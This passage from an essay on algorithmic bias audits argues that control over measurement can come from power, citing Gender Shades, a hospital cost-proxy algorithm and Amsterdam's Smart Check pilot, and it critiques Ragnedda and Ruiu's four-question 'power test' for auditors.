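An audit result may change nothing even if everyone believes it. New York's law, for example, lets an employer keep using a hiring tool no matter how low its impact ratio is. Industry lobbying probably affected that law more by narrowing its definition of a hiring tool than it could have by changing the formula for the ratio.

Control over measurement can also result from power. The president could redefine bias for federal buyers because he already controlled federal purchasing. The leading safety institutes could set the scoring for joint tests partly because they had the computing power to run the tests.

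Better evidence for the argument comes from auditors who had little power to begin with. *Gender Shades* tested face analysis products with no more access than a customer would have. It reported error rates for darker-skinned women separately, and that choice seems to have pushed three companies to improve their products.

A measure probably gives its author influence when a bad score has consequences, such as lost sales or a cancelled contract, and when rivals cannot easily replace it with a measure of their own. That influence may fade as developers learn to score well without improving their systems. Lobbying, lawsuits and elections also shape AI governance, and may matter more.

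### A "power test" for audits

Ragnedda and Ruiu worry about what they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, a developer turns it into a technical target, and an audit then makes the result look objective. To prevent this, they would have auditors ask four questions about any system with serious consequences:

- Who defined the problem, which alternatives did they consider, and why do the chosen data represent the real goal?
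- Who controls the data, the model and the computing infrastructure?
- Who benefits, and who bears the errors and the costs of correcting them?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it put right?

They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator.

The hospital algorithm shows both the value and the limits of the power test. Asking about the chosen data would have drawn attention to the use of cost in place of medical need. But the developer could have plausibly answered that sicker patients cost more. Showing that this answer was wrong required data on patients' actual health, so the test would have to supplement statistical auditing.

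Amsterdam went ahead with its Smart Check pilot even though an advisory council that included welfare recipients had objected. Asking who can challenge a system achieves little if nobody has to act on the challenge. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it, but a legislature or the institution itself would have to grant them that, because an auditor cannot.

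The questions also have no pass mark, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. An auditor chosen and paid by the company might be reluctant to say the system should not exist. It would be more realistic to make the company publish its answers and let the public judge them.

Some of the answers are easy to check. An auditor could follow 50 real appeals and count how many reached someone with the authority to change the decision within a month. Ragnedda and Ruiu also make practical proposals about contracts. They want public bodies to secure access to documentation, incident reports and independent testing, as well as the right to change suppliers without losing essential data. A public body can insist on these terms most easily before it signs a contract.

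The test lacks a question about the audit itself. Auditors should also state who chose the measure, the comparison group and the threshold, and which alternatives they rejected.
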